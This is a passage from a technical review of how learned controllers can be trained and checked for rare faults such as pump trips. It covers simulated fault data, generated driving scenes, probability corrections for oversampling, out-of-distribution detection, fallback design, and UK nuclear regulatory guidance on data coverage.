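| 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 19.1% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 17.9% | 2.5% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

In simulations without faults, the protected system cost 5.3% more to run in the one-zone building and almost exactly the same in the larger one.

However, the test faults were very similar to the training faults, with sudden random values that lasted from one to about five minutes. Xu and colleagues point out that constant errors and slow drift are common in real buildings, but they tested neither. Drift could defeat this design. If a thermometer has read 2.4 degrees low for months, the predictor's recent history is wrong by the same amount, so the prediction may agree with the faulty reading. The ordinary controller also had neither the faulty training data nor the two extra networks, so the comparison cannot show how much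 each helped.

### Learning to control natural circulation in a simulator

Montana and colleagues used Simscape, a commercial tool for assembling physical models from ready-made components, to simulate a submarine reactor's cooling after the loss of a pump. Simscape can represent coolant that is part liquid and part vapour, which is difficult to describe with simple equations. They trained their controller with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the controller's rule can change in each update. The controller chose one of the 256 on/off combinations of eight heaters at every step.

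The trained controller brought the temperature under its limit and held it there from both cold and overheated starts, at several angles. In one long run, the researchers tilted the loop from 0 to 35 degrees. When one leg warmed up, the controller switched off some heaters. The researchers then injected a heat exchanger fault that reduced the cooling, and the controller switched off more heaters.

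The heat exchanger fault was probably absent from training, since the researchers describe varying only the starting temperature, the angle and the sensor errors. But the controller did not need to identify the fault, because a weaker heat exchanger makes the temperature rise, and the controller had already learned to counteract that. A thermometer stuck at a normal value would be much harder to handle because it would hide the rise.

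The researchers also tested what they call robustness to modelling errors by adding errors to the temperature readings. Once the initial transient had passed, the version trained with deliberately misleading errors of up to 1 K kept the loop under its limit with errors of 4 K, but exceeded the limit with larger ones. A version trained with random errors ran fewer heaters near the limit, so the type of error used in training affected how much power the reactor could deliver.

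False sensor readings are a poor way to represent errors in the simulator. If the real pipes have more friction than the simulated ones, the coolant moves more slowly, and no amount of noise in the thermometer readings reproduces that slower flow.

The researchers fitted a decision tree to 6,000 of the controller's decisions to make its rule easier to inspect. The tree matched up to 97% of them using only the current temperature of each leg. It is useful for finding odd behavior, but the 97% is an average over states that the controller visited, so the tree may be less accurate in rare states.

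The study shows that reinforcement learning can find a workable rule for a regime that is hard to model by hand, but not that the rule would work on a submarine. The researchers did not compare the simulator with measurements from a rig or a reactor, or the controller with a simple alternative, such as a rule that switches off heaters one by one near the limit. Their tests began with natural circulation already under way, so they did not cover the pump's coast-down. A reactor's fuel also keeps producing heat after shutdown, unlike heaters, which can be switched off completely.

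### Bad examples from simulators

A simulator can also produce examples that make a model worse. *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) studies a network that predicts how risky different controller settings are for a robot moving among obstacles. Developers usually train such networks on large sweeps of simulated conditions. According to the paper, these sweeps contain too many harmless cases, unreliable labels near the safety boundary, and occasional numerical errors. The network's resulting mistakes are worst in high-risk conditions.

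In one study, researchers estimated how much each training sample raised or lowered the prediction error of a robot's neural network on high-risk test cases. Removing the most harmful 10% of samples cut the error by 35.6%. In a simulated course with 16 obstacles, the robot had three collisions before the removal and none after it. One course is little evidence about collisions, but the fall in prediction error suggests that a smaller, cleaner training set can be better than a larger one. Engineers who use this method need a separate set of test cases for the final score, because they have already used the first set to choose the training data.

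### Do generated driving scenes improve safety?

Researchers have tested generated data most thoroughly in automated driving. A typical program reconstructs a recorded street in 3D, adds a vehicle on a collision course, and generates the images that the automated car's cameras would have recorded. It pairs these images with a path that avoids the crash, and the planner trains on the pairs.

The most informative tests are closed-loop, where the planner's choices move the car and change what its sensors detect next. An open-loop test only compares the planned path with a reference path. Zeng and Dong warn that better open-loop accuracy or more realistic images do not necessarily make closed-loop driving safer.

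Two papers from late 2026, *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang) and *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues), used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark in which another vehicle blocks the car's path or approaches from the front or side. The last column of the table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path in ordinary driving.

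| Study | Planner | Collision rate, before and after | Path error in ordinary driving, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theocharous and colleagues | SparseDrive | 52.7% → 28.2% | 0.61 m → 1.09 m |
| Theocharous and colleagues | UniAD | 66.7% → 65.2% | 1.27 m → 1.25 m |
| Seyam and colleagues | SparseDrive | 28.0% → 12.2% | 0.61 m → 0.67 m |
| Seyam and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | 37.5% → 19.2% | 0.57 m → 0.58 m |

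Three of the four planners improved substantially. The tests were also fairly independent of the training data, because NeuroNCAP produces its images with different software from the programs that made the training scenes.

A large drop in open-loop error does not guarantee a large gain in safety. On new scenes from the same generator, UniAD's open-loop error three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0, but its closed-loop collision rate barely changed. It hit fewer stationary vehicles and slightly more moving ones.

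The collision rates can be compared only within each paper. Both teams started with SparseDrive and measured the same path error in ordinary driving, but before the extra training one found a collision rate of 52.7% and the other 28.0%. This difference is about as large as the improvement either team reports, so details of the test setup must strongly affect the collision rate. Theocharous and colleagues also report SparseDrive's results after the second of five passes through the training data, because its closed-loop performance peaked there. If they chose this version by its NeuroNCAP score, 28.2% is somewhat optimistic.

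Seyam and colleagues needed only 50 scenes per planner, each designed to defeat that planner and repeated until the scenes made up 13.6% of the training samples. To avoid generating video at every step of the search, they fed vehicle positions directly to a copy of the planner's decision-making network. They rejected the 15% of attacks that no driver could have escaped. For each planner, the search took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and producing the final videos took another 70.

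Without this targeting, 50 scripted hazards reduced the collision rate only to 17.9% for SparseDrive and 34.3% for DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by 18.3 percentage points when it trained on scenes designed for it, but by only 6.7 points when it trained on those designed for SparseDrive. A fixed library of dangerous scenes may therefore lose much of its value when developers change the planner.

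The researchers also found that both planners had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions. The planners mostly lacked examples of how to respond to danger, rather than how to recognize it.

More generated data is not always better. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained three planners on mixtures in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data came from its set of dangerous scenes. Open-loop collisions in dangerous scenes were lowest at 100%, but all three planners had their best closed-loop scores at 25% or 50%. The closed-loop test had only ten scenarios, so the best share is uncertain. The pattern fits the table, where SparseDrive's ordinary driving worsened much more when generated images made up 48% of its training data than when they made up 13.6%, although the two teams' methods also differed in other ways.

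Generated scenes can be physically wrong. Xie and colleagues checked peak accelerations against 9.43 m/s², a limit based on tyre braking tests. In scenes from an earlier generator, Challenger, 41.9% of the attacking vehicles exceeded the limit, compared with 3.3% in scenes from their own generator. A planner trained on impossible attacks may learn to treat harmless vehicles as threats. The data shortage that generators are meant to fix also limits what they can produce. Yang, Chitta and colleagues note in *ReSim* that models trained only on expert driving struggle to depict hazardous behavior because their training data contains so little of it.

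Other results are harder to interpret because the same system produced both the training scenes and the test. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that training on generated traffic cut the collision rates of two planners by 55% and 28%, but these rates were measured in the simulator that had generated the traffic. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also reports fewer collisions after training in scenes from the company's own model, which was also used to build the test scenes. A planner may do well in such tests partly by learning the simulator's peculiarities.

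*World Engine* comes closest to a test in service. Its developers took a planner trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving and trained it further on variations of scenes it had handled badly. To avoid making ordinary driving worse, they mixed in real recordings and penalised large departures from the original planner. Collisions fell by up to 45.5% in an industrial simulator with over 10,000 scenarios. The paper estimates by extrapolation that matching the gain on a public benchmark would take about ten times as much ordinary data, while OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* web page says 14 times.

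The planner then drove 200 kilometres on real roads without a disengagement. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate as high as one disengagement every 67 kilometres. There is good evidence that generated scenes can reduce simulated collisions, especially when they target a planner's own weaknesses, but almost no evidence about their effect on crashes on real roads.

### Oversampling and its effect on probabilities

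Once engineers have enough examples of faults, they have to decide how much weight to give them. Oversampling means giving rare cases a larger share of the training data than they have in service. Suppose engineers use simulated pump trips to raise the share of faults from 1.9 per million to 10%, and then train a detector to estimate the probability of a fault. Because faults are so much more common in the training data, the detector's estimates will be far too high for the real plant.

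Engineers can correct them using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds in service = reported odds × (fault odds in service / fault odds in training)

If the detector reports a 90% probability of a fault, the reported odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. The fault odds were 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 in training and are 0.0000019 in service, so

9 × 0.0000019 / 0.111 ≈ 0.00015

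The true probability of a fault is about 0.015%, or one in 6,500. The reading is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a fault by 81, but faults are so rare that one remains unlikely. If three independent sensors each provided evidence this strong, the probability would rise to about 50%. Three consecutive readings from one sensor would not have the same effect, because whatever disturbed the first probably disturbed the others too.

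The correction depends on the training faults looking like real ones. If simulated trips are easier to recognise than real trips, the detector's estimate of the strength of the evidence will be wrong, and changing the odds will not fix that error.

During training or testing, engineers can also correct for oversampling with importance weights. They multiply each sample's error by the share of its condition in service divided by the share of that condition in the data. Here, a fault sample gets a weight of 0.0000019/0.1 = 0.000019 and a normal sample gets 0.9999981/0.9 = 1.11. The weighted average then estimates the error in service.

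The extra fault samples give a more reliable estimate of how the model handles faults if they come from many different trips, even though the weights make faults count for little in the average. If they were copies of the same 600 seconds, the weights would cancel the copying.

### When faults should count for more

A correct probability does not settle what to do. Shutting off the heat source is worthwhile if

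probability of a fault × cost of missing it > probability of no fault × cost of a false alarm

At a fault probability of 0.015%, the loop should shut down if missing a fault costs more than about 6,500 times as much as a false alarm. If an unnecessary shutdown costs $10,000 and a destroyed heat source costs $100 million, the ratio is 10,000, so the loop should shut down even though a fault is very unlikely.

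Overweighting faults in training has the same effect as treating a missed fault as much worse than a false alarm. Raising the share of faults to 10% multiplies their odds by about 58,000. If engineers don't correct for this and shut down whenever the detector reports a fault probability above 50%, they are treating a missed fault as 58,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for a reactor, but it is too high for the loop with the $10,000 shutdowns. It is better to choose the ratio deliberately than to let the size of a simulated data set determine it.

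Each false alarm may also do more harm as the number of alarms grows. If there were only one real fault per 6,500 alarms, operators would soon stop believing them. Frequent alarms are easier to tolerate when the first response is minor, such as reducing the heat load by a tenth, than when it is a full shutdown.

Overweighting failures is harder to correct in a controller than in a detector, because a controller outputs an action rather than a probability that a formula could adjust afterwards. If trips make up a tenth of its training data and its sensors cannot clearly distinguish a trip from normal running, it may keep the coolant unnecessarily cold every day. Engineers have to try several proportions of failure data and measure normal performance at each, as Xie and colleagues did. A sensor that clearly identifies the fault helps, because the controller can then learn a separate response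 to it.

### Checking the data against real faults

Real fault records are usually more valuable for testing than for training. One real trip adds little to thousands of simulated ones for training, but it may be the only independent check on the simulator. Engineers should hold back whole events for testing rather than individual samples. They should also avoid adjusting the simulator until it reproduces a held-back event, since that event would no longer be an independent test.

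A recorded trip reflects the actions of the old controller and the operators, so engineers can start the simulator from the recorded state, feed it those actions, and compare its output with the recording. If they match, engineers have more reason to trust the simulator when the new controller takes over from the same starting point.

The comparison between simulated and real data should cover the whole transient. Suppose the real coolant peaks at 14 degrees above the set point after 40 seconds, and the simulated coolant peaks at 10 degrees after 60 seconds. The two may have the same average temperature over ten minutes, but a controller trained in the simulator would be prepared for a later and lower peak than the real one.

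Where no record exists, engineers can vary whatever they are unsure of. For natural circulation, the main unknown may be how much a stopped pump obstructs the flow. Let D be the temperature difference between the hot and cold sides of the loop, Q the heat load and R the flow resistance. The driving force is proportional to D and friction to R × flow², while the heat carried is proportional to flow × D. Together these give

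D³ ∝ R × Q²

If the true resistance is twice the simulated value, D will be 26% larger than predicted. To keep D at its predicted value, the controller would have to cut the heat load by 29%. Training and testing the controller with a range of resistances can prepare it for this mismatch, but if the range is too wide, it may reduce power unnecessarily.

A mild staged fault can narrow the range. Engineers could stop the pump at 10% of the usual heat load and measure D. If it is 8 degrees, the formula predicts 37 degrees at full load, with no need to stop the pump there. They can check the formula by repeating the test at 5%. D should be 59% higher at 10% load than at 5%. If it is not, friction at low flow probably follows a different law, and the prediction for full load is unreliable.

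Even a good match between simulation and reality leaves much uncertainty about the controller. If the controller handles all of three real trips, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is still 63%. Thousands of successful simulated trips cannot lower that limit unless engineers have separate evidence that the simulator is right.

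## What should a controller do in conditions its data still do not cover?

A learned controller will eventually meet a condition that its data do not cover, however carefully engineers list faults and collect data. The system then has to detect the condition and switch to a safer fallback. Detection can be easy for a fault that engineers have foreseen. For example, a speed sensor on the pump's rotor can reveal a trip within seconds, and a fixed rule can respond. Out-of-distribution detection is for faults that have no dedicated sensor or that nobody listed.

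### Three signs of unfamiliar conditions

One sign that the data do not cover a condition is its distance from the recorded examples. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is expressed in standard deviations and accounts for how variables usually move together. Suppose the coolant's excess temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees in the log, and the extra pump speed varies around 1.2 times that excess with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the coolant is 0.5 degrees too warm and the extra speed is 0.6, the distance is 1. If the extra speed is −0.6 instead, each reading is still ordinary on its own, but the distance is √(1² + 12²), or about 12.

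The measured distance from the training data depends on which variables engineers include. Just after a trip, the temperature has barely changed and the controller is still commanding the usual speed, so a distance based on those two variables stays small. If engineers use the measured rotor speed instead, the distance grows within seconds.

*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) used this distance to decide when to trust a neural network that imitates MAAP, a physics code for nuclear accidents. The accidents all began with the loss of the water that cools a reactor's pumps and other equipment. For each accident, the researchers averaged the distance between the network's predicted states and the training data. The average was larger for a failed prediction than for a successful one 89.5%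 of the time. This is an AUROC of 0.895, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers accepted the roughly 37% of predictions with the smallest distances and sent the rest to MAAP. None of the accepted predictions was worse than a constant prediction of each variable's average. However, about 9% were badly wrong about the core's exit temperature or when it would pass a critical level, and the distance predicted these errors poorly. The researchers chose the cut-off after comparing several on the same accidents, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

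Another sign is disagreement. Engineers train several models on the same data and measure how far their predictions differ, expecting them to differ most where data are scarce. But models with the same blind spot can agree and all be wrong. The cooling loop's log from a single gain determined only that a − 1.2·b = 0.5, so three models fitted to it might have learned these values:

| Model | a | b | Prediction for x = 1 and u = 1.2 |
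|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose the pump trips, so b falls to zero while a stays at 1.1 for the moment. The controller still commands 1.2 units of extra speed per degree. The true excess at the next step is 1.1 degrees. The models all make the same prediction, which is wrong by 0.6 degrees, so their disagreement is zero.

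In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) found a similar failure in models that predict what a simulated robot's camera will show as the robot pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual value, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any physical change did.

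The models had not used the block's motion between camera frames, which would reveal a slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect a more varied set of models to help only if the models also use this motion. The study covers one simulated task and three models, which had much less training than the published model they were based on. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that, for similar models, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 near the training data but only 0.03 under random actions.

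The third sign is the error that a model of normal operation makes in predicting the next reading. This error doubled on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. Prediction error had the best average AUROC, at 0.874, compared with 0.720 for disagreement and 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance. The best detector for a stuck engine control scored 0.919, but when a fault changed the lander's motion only while the main engine was firing, no detector scored above 0.636. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, because the comparison used one simulated task and 20 runs per fault.

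A controller can use distance and disagreement to rule out an action before taking it, but it can measure prediction error only after the plant has responded. The error can also drift during a normal run, and *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an alarm may reflect this drift rather than a fault. Engineers should therefore compare the error during a start-up with the error at the same point in earlier start-ups.

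All three signs are indirect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors measure either a model's uncertainty or how far its internal features are from the usual ones, and that neither is the same as measuring whether an input is unfamiliar. They found that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch. Failure-free data can also mislead detectors, as it did in Yu and colleagues' steering experiments.

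### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration sets the threshold using normal runs alone. Engineers set aside n normal runs that they did not use for training and give each run one score, such as its largest prediction error. To limit false alarms to a share α, they rank the scores from smallest to largest and use the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose they have 19 normal start-ups of the cooling loop and will accept false alarms in 10% of start-ups. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest scores are 1.1, 1.4 and 1.9 degrees, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 1.4 degrees.

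The method works because the next normal start-up is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%. That 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 start-ups that engineers might have recorded. For any particular set, there is about an 8% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 20%. Limiting false alarms to 1% requires at least 99 normal runs, which a loop that starts up once a month would take more than eight years to produce.

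The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not ensure that the detector will recognize unfamiliar conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which applies the method to robots, states the limit only for new successful runs. A detector that gave every run a random score would satisfy the guarantee, yet it would raise the alarm in only 10% of start-ups with a pump trip, the same rate as in normal start-ups.

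Even the limit on false alarms assumes that new normal runs resemble the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot can break this assumption. Consecutive readings within a run also depend on one another, which is a good reason to give each run a single score. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) recommends a separate monitor to check whether the calibration still covers the plant's current regime.

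Engineers who have data on dangerous states can calibrate the threshold on those states instead. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a learned controller of a local power grid. It sets the threshold so that all but a chosen share of the known critical states trigger a fallback. This limits missed alarms, but only for the kinds of critical state in the calibration data.

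### Learning normal operation first

If a few abnormal examples exist, engineers can reserve them for setting the threshold. Nie, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (June 2026), using C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated records of aircraft engines wearing out. They trained their model only on engines with at least 125 cycles of life left and counted an engine as abnormal once it had 30 or fewer. The model's score combines the error in predicting the next readings, how poorly the other sensors explain each reading, and the distance from the usual normal state.

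C-MAPSS has four subsets. The table compares the model, given no abnormal examples, with two simpler detectors that measure distance from normal data. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Subset | Operating conditions | Fault types | Nie and colleagues' model | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | over 0.999 | 0.996 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.524 | 0.991 |
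| FD003 | 1 | 2 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 | 0.984 | 0.497 | 0.996 |

The model performed well without having seen a fault, but measuring distance to the nearest recorded examples worked better on every subset. Mahalanobis distance was excellent with one operating condition but no better than guessing with six. It models normal data as a single cluster around an average, which describes six separate conditions poorly.

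The model did learn how the sensor readings relate to one another. Nie and colleagues replaced some readings with normal readings from a different operating condition, so that each value was plausible but the combination was not. On FD002 and FD004, the model flagged every such case. When the replacements came from the same condition, it flagged fewer than 10% of cases.

The abnormal examples were less helpful. On FD004, the model detected 91% of abnormal cases with a threshold set from normal data alone. Resetting the threshold using one abnormal example reduced detection to 44% but eliminated false alarms. Detection was 67% with eight examples and 98% with the whole abnormal calibration set. A threshold based on one or two examples depends heavily on how severe those examples are.

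Nie and colleagues report that AUROC on FD004 rose to 0.998 with eight abnormal examples, and they attribute the rise to the threshold. But moving a threshold cannot change AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the cases. They also report an AUROC of 0.998 for the sensor-consistency measure alone, so the weighting of the three measures probably changed too.

### When healthy operation looks like a fault

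A fault detector trained on normal operation learns only the normal conditions in its records. Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues note in *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* that such detectors generally work very well when the recorded healthy conditions clearly represent those in use. They may report a fault when a healthy system enters a new operating regime. For example, a detector trained only on a cooling loop's summer records may raise false alarms throughout its first winter.

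Start-ups and load changes cause the same difficulty. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, point out that most published detection methods assume the plant is in a steady state, an assumption that may not hold when a reactor follows changes in demand. They trained their model of a research reactor on normal data and aimed to cover start-up, power changes and shutdown as well as steady running.

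Some faults produce the same readings as changes in a healthy system. If the loop's thermometer reads 2.4 degrees low, the logged temperature settles 0.48 degrees above the set point. It settles at the same value if the thermometer is accurate but warm river water adds 0.24 degrees at every step. The model's prediction error is 0.24 degrees in both cases, so no threshold on that error can separate them. Yet the coolant is 2.88 degrees too warm in the first case and only 0.48 in the second. Engineers would need another sensor, such as a second thermometer, to tell the difference.

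Adding more healthy conditions to the training data reduces false alarms but can hide faults among the variation. Arias Chao and colleagues suggest training a separate detector for each condition if they are very different. Their own method adds quantities calculated from a physical model of the engine and outperformed detectors that used sensor data alone.

Another option is to have the detector flag every anomaly and then filter out the harmless ones with a second model. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses an AI model that interprets images as the filter. This should reduce unnecessary stops, but the filter may also discard a real fault that looks harmless, so engineers have to test it on faults as well as on harmless anomalies.

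### Responding to a pump trip

Detection is useful only if the response is safe. Suppose again that the coolant warms by 1 degree per minute after a trip at full load, and that the heat source shuts off at 15 degrees. There are five main responses:

| Response | Effect after the trip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the controller's outputs | None, if it can change only the pump speed | Limits taken from normal records may block the right action |
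| Narrow the operating domain | Safe if the heat load was already low enough for natural circulation | Lost output every day |
| Switch to a fallback | Cuts the heat load to a level that natural circulation can remove | Depends on detecting the trip and choosing the right level |
| Stop | Shuts off the heat source | Some sources keep producing heat |
| Hand over to a person | An operator decides what to do | May take too long |

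Limits on a controller's output are the easiest safeguard to add. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), on data-centre cooling, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest allowed one. Software can enforce these limits exactly, but limits on future sensor readings, such as temperatures, hold only if the prediction model is right, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. A model of normal operation is wrong after a trip, so it cannot ensure that temperatures stay within their limits.

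The limits may come from the same incomplete records as the controller. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier data-centre controller whose safe range was based on historical data where available, with a cap on the size of each change. Suppose the loop's controller can also change the heat load, but its limits keep the load at or above half its normal level because the log contains nothing lower during steady running. Those limits would prevent the larger cut that a trip requires. A cap of one percentage point per minute would also be dangerous. Going from full load to 30% would take 70 minutes, and the coolant would reach 15 degrees long before then.

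Narrowing the domain works best for conditions that operators can avoid, as when Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways. Operators cannot prevent a pump trip by declaring it outside the domain. They can limit the heat load in advance so that a trip is harmless, but a 30% limit would leave 70% of the loop's capacity unused. That limit is reasonable for a few weeks while engineers collect data, but expensive to keep permanently.

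A fallback preserves full output in normal conditions. For the loop, it could be a fixed rule that cuts the heat load to 30% whenever the rotor slows unexpectedly. If a staged test at 10% load gave a difference of 8 degrees between the hot and cold sides, the formula for natural circulation predicts a difference of about 17 degrees at 30%. The rule is adequate if the loop can tolerate a difference of, say, 25 degrees.

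Stopping is the simplest response if the loop's heat source is an electric heater, but a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, so a safe stop has to include a way to remove the remaining heat. In a representative accident simulated by Jeong and colleagues, the water level fell sharply and began to uncover the core after 15 to 20 hours.

Designers can combine all these responses. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned controller for Google's data centres that rejects actions it is unsure of. Software in the cloud checks its commands against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks them again. If the controller breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Rules written by engineers serve as a backup, and operators can take over at any time. The developers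 also kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. It still cut energy use for cooling by about 30% on average.

### Designing the handover

Engineers have to design and test the handover as carefully as the controller, and the first constraint is time. An alarm triggered by the rotor's speed sensor gives an operator almost 15 minutes before the protection system acts, while one triggered only when the coolant is 12 degrees too warm leaves three minutes. An operator who needs five minutes to diagnose the fault and respond has enough time only with the earlier alarm.

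Real emergencies can be slower than this but much more confusing. Jeong and colleagues describe control-room operators under stress, facing rapidly changing readings and cascades of alarms. It is therefore better for an automatic rule to cut the heat load at once and leave the operator to decide what happens next.

Whoever takes over also needs to know the state of the plant. For the loop, this means the measured rotor speed, the raw temperature readings, the latest commands and the reason for the alarm. The controller should not pass on its temperature estimate alone, because that estimate may be what has gone wrong. Bumpless transfer can smooth the change in commands where that is safe.

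The conditions for returning control to the learned controller are easy to overlook. Once the fallback has cut the heat load, the coolant temperature may settle near its set point even though the pump is still stopped. A detector that relies on temperature would then return control to the learned controller, which would raise the heat load again. The coolant would warm and the cycle would repeat. Control should return only once the pump is running, the flow and temperature have been steady for a set time, and somebody has identified the cause of the trip.

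*Compensation for undefined behaviors during robot task execution by switching controllers* (Suzuki, Mori and Ogata, 2020) describes a robot arm with a similar condition built in. When something knocks the arm off course, a simple controller brings it back to its starting posture. The learned controller resumes from there because its training runs began in that posture. The system in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which cooled two commercial buildings, relied on people instead. If anyone manually switched off the learned controller, an operator had to switch it back on.

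Testing has to cover the whole sequence from detection to recovery. If the detector detects 90% of trips in time and the fallback succeeds in 95% of those cases, together they handle only 85.5% of trips. A perfect fallback would raise this to 90%. Engineers can simulate trips at many heat loads and points in operation, including start-up, and stage a few mild ones on the real loop with the operators who would have to respond.

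### Does the fallback know any more than the controller?

A serious objection to fallbacks is that they may have the same gaps as the controller they replace. If nobody has recorded a pump trip, the engineers who write the fallback have not seen one either, and the operators may never have practised for one. The engineers may also base the fallback on the same wrong model of the loop as the original controller. If the two controllers share a thermometer, a fault in it makes both fail.

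The best reply is that a fallback has to do less than the learned controller. It doesn't have to save energy or hold the temperature exactly, so it can be simple enough for engineers to justify without the controller's training data. The rule that cuts the heat load to 30% depends on a rotor sensor, one staged test and a physical formula that engineers can check with a second test. The simple controller in Suzuki and colleagues' robot does not rely on the training data either. The fallback in the power-grid study calculates its actions from the network's equations and equipment limits.

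A simple fallback can still depend on the same things as the main controller. Engineers should list what the two share, including sensors, actuators, software, data and assumptions, and ask whether the fallback would still work if any of these failed. This is harder when the fallback is itself learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes robots that use large AI models to choose or generate a fallback on the spot. Such a system may handle situations that no engineer anticipated, but engineers cannot test each fallback in advance. For a known fault such as a pump trip, a fixed rule with its own sensor is the better choice.

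## What must developers show regulators about the coverage of their data?

In March 2026, Adelard completed a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on how the regulator could safely allow AI in nuclear operations. The report describes in unusual detail what training data should cover, but it is commissioned research that operators do not have to follow. ONR publishes it on its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* web page, alongside Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which proposes further research.

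Most of what regulators have published about the coverage of training data is advice, which developers are not required to follow. A law binds everyone it covers, while a standard binds developers only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

### Training data as a specification

Engineers can usually specify how conventional software should respond to its inputs and then check that it does. Adelard points out that this is often impossible for a learned system, so the training data serve as the specification. If a cooling controller's training data contain no pump trips, the controller has no specification for them, even if its requirements document mentions them.

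Adelard says that the data must cover the entire range of inputs, including accident conditions and failures of other components, such as sensors. Developers should also allow for sensor noise and drift. A plant often relies most heavily on its safety functions during faults, but real data contains few faults, so Adelard suggests over-representing hazardous cases. For example, the training data for a leak detector might contain far more leaks than any plant would experience.

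Developers would justify their data under three principles, which Adelard adapts from older safety arguments based on equipment's service history:

- **Relevance:** the data apply to the intended use.
- **Integrity:** the data are trustworthy, without wrong labels or missing variables.
- **Sufficiency and completeness:** there are enough data for training and testing, and they cover the region in which the system will operate.

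The cooling loop's ten-year log is highly relevant because it comes from the loop itself, but it contains only one pump trip, so it is far from complete. Simulated trips can fill in the missing heat loads, but their relevance depends on the simulator. The principles can also conflict, as when deleting outliers to protect integrity removes most of the only recorded trip. Adelard does not say how much data is enough, and it calls for more research on applying the principles to machine learning.

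Adelard also doubts that developers could build much confidence in a model trained only on simulated data. Even the most detailed simulators simplify reality, and researchers only partly understand how small changes in the data affect the finished model. Adelard suggests using simulated data to supplement other sources. A controller trained entirely in a simulator, like the one for the submarine reactor, would therefore be hard to justify.

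If developers split one data set into training and test parts, any condition missing from the set is missing from both parts, so the test cannot reveal the gap. Tests of conventional software concentrate on boundary values because engineers can predict what happens between them, but a learned model can fail far from any boundary. Adelard also advises against relying on a model's own confidence scores during operation. It concludes that the safety argument must rest on the whole system's ability to tolerate or catch the AI's failures.

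### The duty on UK nuclear operators

UK nuclear regulations require the company that runs a nuclear site to show that it has reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". They leave the method to the operator, so they do not specify how many pump trips a data set should contain.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how regulators and operators examined two proposed uses of AI: checking radiographs of welds and sorting nuclear waste. They found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation. But ONR says the report is not a formal regulatory position, and both proposals use AI to classify things. A controller acts on the plant directly, so the case for using one would probably be harder to make.

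The weld example has a data shortage similar to the cooling loop's. Good manufacturing makes defects rare, so there are few to learn from. ONR wants developers to decide at the outset whether synthetic data or data from other applications would be appropriate.

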